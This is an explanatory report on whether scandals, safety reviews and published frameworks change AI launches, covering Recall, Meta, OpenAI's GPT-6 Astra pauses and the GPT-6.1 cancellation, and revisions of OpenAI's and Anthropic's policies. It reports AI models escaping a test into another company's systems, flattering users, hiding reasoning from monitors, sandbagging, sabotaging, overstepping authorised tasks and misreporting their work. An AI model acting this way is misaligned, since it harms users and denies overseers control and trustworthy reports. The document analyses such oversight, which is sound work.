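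The filter was the weakest of the changes. In December 2024 the website Tom's Hardware found that the filter recognised payment pages on shopping sites but let Recall save a card number typed into Notepad. When Beaumont tried Recall again in April 2025, he found the database much better protected. But a PIN was still enough to open it, so a controlling partner who knew the PIN could read months of the user's private messages. The developers of the messaging app Signal did not want to rely on Microsoft's filter, so in May 2025 they blocked Recall from capturing the app's windows.

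In 2026 Hagenah released a new version of the tool. It waited until the user unlocked Recall, then collected the screenshots as Windows passed them to another program, leaving the encrypted store intact. Microsoft did not consider this a security flaw. It is still a real weakness, though a thief now has to get malicious software running on the computer and wait for the owner to open Recall.

The delay left Microsoft's new laptops without their main attraction for ten months. But companies buy a large share of Windows computers, and few would want one that let malware easily read their confidential data. Fixing the database was therefore in Microsoft's commercial interest once the problem was widely known.

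### Three days at Meta, and a switch in Firefox

A company can also remove a feature without changing how it makes decisions. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, with a feature that let people make pictures using other people's public Instagram accounts. Meta turned the feature on by default for those accounts. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and other critics included the talent agency CAA (Lindsay, 2026, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*). On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature, saying it had "missed the mark" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*).

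Meta withdrew the feature without announcing a council or new review step. The feature was three days old, so few people could have come to depend on it and withdrawing it was easy. It is unclear whether Meta would stop a similar feature before launch, since it released this one six months after the Grok scandal had shown how people react when a company lets strangers make pictures of them.

The backlash against Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, produced a lasting feature. Users were furious when its new chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, talked about bringing AI into Firefox, although the AI features were optional. Mozilla sped up work on AI Controls, a setting that turns off some or all of them. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "Almost nobody used it." In the months after its release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely, and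 3% turned off particular features.

The angry users may have been a tiny minority, but most people leave most settings alone, some will not have known about this one, and the angriest may already have changed browsers. Enzor-DeMeo argues that people value being able to opt out even if they don't do it. That may be true, but the browser worked the same way as before for at least 96% of users.

Microsoft and Meta both started with a controversial feature switched on by default. If most people keep the default settings, Microsoft's later decision to ship Recall switched off probably protected more people than any filter could.

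### Which faults respond to public measurement

Companies respond best to a published fault when fixing it also makes the product more attractive. No customer wanted Microsoft's software to misjudge darker-skinned women, or wanted Recall to leak their data. But xAI had advertised Grok's permissiveness, and some customers chose Grok for it. Publishing test results embarrasses a company only if its customers dislike what the test found. When customers want the feature that critics object to, a regulator or a court has a better chance of changing it than a journalist does, because it can make the feature cost more than it earns.

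A product is also more likely to test better if the fault stays the same from one test to the next. A set of parliamentary portraits does not change in response to the software, so a lower error rate in August means that the program has improved. But people who want a nude picture of a colleague keep rewording the request, and a chatbot that refuses 100 versions of it may accept the next. This difficulty explains only part of Grok's record, because its rivals refused the same prompts that it accepted.

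Products tend to improve only on what is measured. Face-analysis companies corrected their products' guesses about sex, but errors persisted in matching faces. xAI cleaned up the public replies that reporters could count most easily, but the problem continued in its app. A good retest therefore has to include tasks and product versions that the original scandal did not involve.

Public tests are least useful against a fault that a company introduces with its next update, because outsiders can test an update only once it is public. Anyone who tested Grok in June 2025 would have found nothing like the posts of 8 July, because the update that caused them did not yet exist. To catch such a fault earlier, people inside the company must review the change before its release.

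## Do added safety reviews stop or delay the release of new AI models?

Safety reviews have both delayed and stopped new models at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, until it had stronger safeguards. In September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found the model more deceptive than earlier ones. Earlier reviews had less effect. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public without approval from a joint safety board, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT despite some of its own testers' doubts. The 2026 reviews seem to have worked better because OpenAI had tests for the faults in question and had already promised to treat such faults as a reason not to launch.

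### A safety board that Microsoft went around

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

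Kokotajlo said that after the board learned of the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely. Microsoft said that the wider release, unlike the test, had gone through a review. The chatbot released in February 2023 threatened some users and told a journalist it loved him, so the review did not catch everything.

OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Such episodes contributed to the distrust that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

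The joint board had the authority to approve or refuse plans, which most reviewers in the interview studies lacked. But it relied on the companies to submit their plans, and Microsoft could reach the public without doing so.

### OpenAI's chain of review

Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which it still uses in revised form. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff studies test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and the board of directors can reverse their decision. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that OpenAI had set separate danger thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further.

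OpenAI announced the team that runs the tests, and its plan for a policy of this kind, in October 2023, about three weeks before the dismissal, so the board crisis does not account for all of these changes. The crisis may have affected who had the final say, since the new arrangement gave the directors an explicit right to overrule management.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer link to a scandal. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later the board set up the committee and made Altman a member, which meant he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay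 a release until the company had addressed any safety concerns.

The committee therefore has the veto that most ethics boards lack, but outsiders don't know whether it has ever used that power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A month later, OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as advisory.

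### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said, including plainly bad ideas, and encouraged some users' anger or delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened another one that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

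OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging trial numbers than to its testers' vague unease. Like the reviewers whom engineers asked for a passing score, the testers could say that something was wrong but not how wrong it was, and none of the company's release tests measured flattery. A New York Times investigation later found that people who tried the new version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to trust the trial.

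The review had already approved the update, and OpenAI rolled it back because of the backlash. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also said it would test for flattery before future releases.

This promise is harder to keep when a model is ready for release than it is to make after an embarrassing week. Over the next 16 months, there was no public case of OpenAI cancelling a major model because of it.

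### From a breach to a pause

The summer and autumn of 2026 tested OpenAI's reviews much harder:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra may have reached its highest level of danger in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
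| 28 August | It restarts the largest training run it had put on hold |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra; it publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| 1 October | The second pause ends |
| 17 November | It publishes the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra |
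| 18 November | It publishes an account of how it manages risk from training to release |

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off when the models got past the barriers meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

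A launch review could not have prevented the harm, because it happened during testing. OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let each project resume as it became safe. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had not previously monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools, and that its closest monitoring had covered the work it considered most dangerous.

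On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, a model that was not involved in the breach. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

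On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development for safety reasons.

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of what caused the slowdown. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused the training after the breach to strengthen the systems it trained models on. The breach and the framework probably explain different parts of the slowdown. The breach is enough to explain why OpenAI immediately restricted models that could run code, since it did this before it knew how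 capable Astra was. The framework better explains the special rules for Astra, which had not broken into anything.

This is good evidence that a written policy changed what a company did. OpenAI had published the framework more than two and a half years earlier, before it knew which model would reach the threshold, and people applied it within hours of the test results. Without the framework, OpenAI would still have been cautious after the breach, but it would have had less reason to tell the public about an unreleased model that had not misbehaved.

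OpenAI said the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff now had to investigate the most serious alerts within 30 minutes and pause the work if they could not show by then that an alert was false.

### What the delay changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but did not say how long the release would have taken otherwise. By OpenAI's own tests, users got a safer model than they would have had in early August. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises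 and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. With its normal safeguards off, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI restricted the product too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also added a monitor that could interrupt a customer's task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised, and warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

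The review found one decline, in how easily developers can monitor the model for misbehaviour. They often do this by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was better than Sol at controlling these notes and less likely to put incriminating information in them. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

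OpenAI published the problem that reviewers had measured in Astra, but released the model without solving it. The company argued that Astra had escaped notice mostly when researchers told it to try, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol did. That is a reasonable defence, but the two findings are not independent. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to protect the public from Astra, and monitoring is less reliable when a model is better at hiding its reasoning.

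With Astra, OpenAI also began requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before it used them widely inside the company. Lehane (2026) described this evaluation as mandatory in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The breach had shown that a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, and the new requirement addresses that risk.

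### A second pause

The August reforms did not end the incidents. In early September it emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it (Fortune, 2026). Later that month OpenAI faced criticism for waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that would also bind its rivals.

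OpenAI needed a second pause a month after the first, which counts against its August safeguards. But the second pause also suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop. In July it restricted its models only after they had got into another company's systems, while in September limited internet access was enough to prompt a pause.

### What the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

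Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model kept to what the user had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These faults are worse together, because a model that oversteps and hides it gives the user no chance to undo the damage.

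They also mattered more because customers depend more on a model's reports when they supervise it less. Gangwar (2026) explained in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

It is less clear who decided to cancel Astra 6.1. Jain explained the decision to the press, but that does not establish whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether the board's committee was involved. OpenAI mentioned neither body in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the cancellation "seemingly unilateral" and says OpenAI made the right choice, but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

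### What the cancellation cost

The timing was bad for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that cared only about October's sales would probably have released the model, perhaps with a warning.

Still, OpenAI gave up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. It already had a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. It also kept the base model, the expensive foundation that developers train further, and said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page, which collects its safety reports, includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company did not abandon the whole 6.1 line.

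OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If it served the purpose OpenAI had intended for GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. That delay is short by most standards but not by those of the AI industry, where OpenAI had released three models in September alone.

The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have cost OpenAI money. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and one bad incident at a large customer could have cost more than a late launch. Fixing the faults also made the product better, as it did with the face-analysis software that misjudged darker-skinned women.

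### Why OpenAI stopped this model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and dropped its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the end of the month. During both decisions, the company had the same leaders and rivals and a recent breach to worry about. The clearest difference is in the test results. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore best explain why OpenAI dropped it after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

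A fault does not stop a launch by itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though testers had sensed a fault in it. By September 2026 the company had said that deception could block a launch, and with GPT-6 Astra it had introduced a new set of alignment tests that focused on whether a model respects its limits. Without those tests, GPT-6.1 Astra's problems might have reached managers as another vague impression. OpenAI has not said that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its 2025 promise, so the link is an inference, but the case almost exactly matches what the promise described.

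The safety-case guidelines can't be credited with the cancellation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on the day the cancellation became public, and it deals with training rather than release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet claiming to have them.

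Public alarm probably made managers less willing to take risks. It had grown since GPT-6 Astra's release, with the newly reported incidents and the second pause, so the two models are harder to compare. The pause also stopped OpenAI from training its most capable models from 20 September. If that included GPT-6.1 Astra, engineers could not retrain it in time for an early October launch, which would help explain why OpenAI dropped the version instead of postponing it.

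OpenAI faced indirect pressure from government. By August, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). In September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules and supporting California bills it had not previously endorsed. Releasing a model that OpenAI had rated more deceptive in its own tests would have undermined that campaign. But Jackson complained that no government had the power to judge whether the model was safe enough to release.

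Without the new tests, OpenAI would quite possibly have released GPT-6.1 Astra and learned of its faults from customers. Even with them, the company might have launched the model with extra monitoring if the summer had been calm, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning. The review therefore deserves substantial credit for the cancellation, but some of its influence came from the scandals around it. Ahlawat and colleagues found the same pattern in ethics teams, which gained control over products during a crisis and lost it later.

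### Was it a publicity stunt?

Jackson was not persuaded that OpenAI was advertising the danger of GPT-6.1 Astra to make it sound powerful, but expected sceptics to say so, as they often do about AI companies. Many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and OpenAI must have noticed that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The faults are another reason to doubt the charge. A model that is too good at hacking may impress customers, but one that oversteps its instructions and lies about it would probably put them off. Jain's reported verdict was also rather flat for an advertisement. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

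OpenAI tried to benefit from its caution. It called the August slowdown "pacing", published its training guidelines on the day of the news, and used its willingness to stop as an argument in Washington. But a company can make a sacrifice for good reasons and then boast about it. The charge that the caution was for show would be stronger if OpenAI had given up nothing, or if it had released the same model a few weeks later under another name.

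### Did GPT-6.2 Astra fix the faults?

GPT-6.2 Astra is important because of the second possibility. OpenAI published its safety report on the model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. It has separate sections on deception and on OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work at lower cost.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI thought the model met its standard. It is weaker evidence that the model is honest and obedient, because OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing mark and made the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one of keeping to its authorised task and one of reporting what it did. The fair test of a repair is therefore whether GPT-6.2 Astra does at least as well as GPT-6 Astra in both.

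Even that might not be enough, because GPT-6 Astra was not a very safe benchmark. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it had received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But on the day the GPT-6.1 cancellation became public, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in its own simulations Astra had carried out a range of unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For instance, Astra had used false identities to deceive software developers.

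Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI had worked all summer on the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach, and its tests included a version of that situation. The institute tested the model in a different situation. Training a model not to repeat a known mistake may not teach it the general rule. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which might excuse some of its behaviour. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for these tests, pointed out that the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

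So GPT-6.2 Astra could pass OpenAI's two evaluations and still overstep in situations that OpenAI did not anticipate. The institute could best check for this by running GPT-6.2 Astra through the same simulations it gave GPT-6 Astra. A test of hacking ability would not show whether the model oversteps, since a very capable model may still follow its instructions.

OpenAI had meanwhile changed its procedures again. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The extra review comes early enough to catch a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's before most employees use the model, and long before the company promises customers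 a launch date.

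## Do AI companies keep the safety policies they publish?

OpenAI wrote its own new review stages and can change them. Most large AI developers have published the safety policies they promised, but the leading developers have since weakened the parts most likely to stop a launch. The studies that score companies on these policies mostly count documents, so a company can score well without ever holding back a model. Published thresholds have still changed some launches, most clearly the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

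### What the scores count

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and reporting on their safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searches the companies' own publications for evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks that followed against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

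Two regular indices have a broader scope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates how much developers disclose about their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, grades safety practices as a whole.

| | Companies | What earns points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Published evidence, up to the end of 2024, of keeping a promise | Average 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
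| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | What the framework commits the company to, on 65 criteria | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Average 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Grades from seven experts on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026 | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

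Wang and colleagues counted a company as failing wherever it disclosed nothing. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have excellent security that they keep private to avoid helping thieves, and others hardly develop models. None of the study's 30 questions covers whether a company delayed or cancelled a model. The closest one covers whether a company reports the adversarial testing it used to decide that a model was fit for release.

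In their Seoul promises, the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

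In the frameworks that did exist, Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say. A company that adopted the best feature of every framework would have scored only 54%. These scores measure how much a company promises, not whether it keeps its promises.

The average score in the transparency index fell partly because the index changed. The 2025 edition included new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

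The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading conduct, because its reviewers also consider how companies respond when their products are accused of causing harm and what work the companies do for armed forces. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models neared a danger threshold. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

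Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The reviewers finished gathering evidence two months before OpenAI slowed Astra, a step that might have improved OpenAI's grade.

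### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's tests and limits. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer technical report in late April. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on significant new models, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it handled their risks.

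Google said the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. Calling it experimental is a weak excuse, since the public could still use the model. But a late report does not prove that the tests were late, and the White House promise included no deadline for publishing.

The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say when it would publish safety reports for future models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

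When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a report comparing the model with the company's danger thresholds. The protest may have helped bring this about, but Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for such models, which asks for safety documentation, so it had a legal reason to publish promptly. Nothing suggests that the protest delayed or altered either model.

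### How OpenAI rewrote its framework

Anyone can check the Future of Life Institute's finding about weakened promises by comparing the old and new texts. OpenAI (2023) called its original Preparedness Framework a "living document". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Allowed at High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
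| Developing it further | Only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |
| Critical hacking ability | Exploits flaws "across all software projects" | Exploits flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework |

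OpenAI's rule on releases changed less than it seems to have. Under the old text, "medium" described a model with its safeguards in place, so a very capable model could pass then too. Under the new version, OpenAI rates the model's ability and its safeguards separately, which is clearer. But "sufficiently minimize" lets OpenAI decide how much is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

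The new definition of Critical hacking ability is stricter on OpenAI. One condition in the 2023 wording was that a model could exploit flaws in all software, which perhaps no model will ever do. Astra could exploit flaws in many well-protected systems, and OpenAI cited this when it rated Astra Critical. Under the 2023 wording, the company might have had less reason to slow down in August 2026, though Astra could still have met an alternative condition, about planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, which stayed the same.

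The clause about rivals lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and if it judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause reflects the fact that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company promises only to be a little safer than the most careless one, a single careless release can lower everyone's standards. Stelling and colleagues raise this worry about several of the frameworks.

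Another part of the framework lets rivals affect OpenAI's decision without any public admission, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. In its announcements, OpenAI justified Astra's release by the model's own safeguards and did not rely on either provision.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category because it now defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. The definition excludes the harm that the flattering version of ChatGPT did in individual conversations later that month. The old category dealt mainly with propaganda and scams, so it might not have covered this harm either.

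OpenAI also changed its plans for testing. In 2023 it planned to test versions of each model retrained for a particular misuse, such as hacking. In 2025 it still planned to test a version that rarely refuses, but suggested this retraining mainly for models whose weights it intends to publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

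OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work. At the end of September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new safety practices.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

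Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what the company will do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety goals and for risk reports, with rules for outside review. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

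Anthropic (2026) said the revision drew on more than two years' experience. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company doubted that it could achieve the protections required at the highest levels alone. Governments and other developers had also not adopted similar rules to the extent it had hoped. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

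Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic may well be right that if one careful company paused, a careless one could take the lead. But this was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what rivals did. A promise to pause matters most when the company would lose its lead by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because pausing would have set it back more than before.

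Dropping a promise is a little easier to defend if nobody could carry it out. If a test cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies will argue about the result instead of pausing. Yet Anthropic could have fixed that problem by setting a cautious threshold, for example by treating an unclear result as a breach. OpenAI did much the same with Astra, acting because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

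Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to the change log in its latest version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. To its credit, Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that compare each recent version with the one before, so readers can judge the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification.

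The policy is still in use. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before the company was due to go public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing"). The Future of Life Institute responded by criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. The activation would count as affecting a product only if Anthropic then delayed a release or put tighter limits on it.

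### Changing the rule just before a launch

Critics of these revisions argue that a promise does not constrain a launch if the company can change the promise first. The timing of one earlier revision supports them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used its third level of protection. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the revision had narrowed the security required at that level. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop employees from stealing a model's weights if they already had access to systems that handle them.

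Few companies could stop such a thief, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic had written that requirement itself. The company found it unrealistic just when it was about to apply, and no longer had to meet it.

OpenAI could have done the same in August 2026 by redefining Critical hacking ability, but it slowed down instead. One reason may be that rewriting a published rule attracts attention, as Google found when it deleted its ban on weapons work. A company that changes its policy in a quiet month suffers little for it, but doing so after telling the public that a model may be dangerous would be much more embarrassing. A published threshold is therefore a weak constraint until the company announces that a model is close to it, which is a good reason to require early announcements.

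### Launches that a threshold changed

Published thresholds have mostly changed what companies add to a model before release, not whether they release it. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might reach High ability in biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before it could release a model with that rating. The company says it strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing as its models approached the threshold.

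Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and with filters to block such help. The threshold in its safety policy changed the product users got, although Anthropic had loosened part of the security standard the week before.

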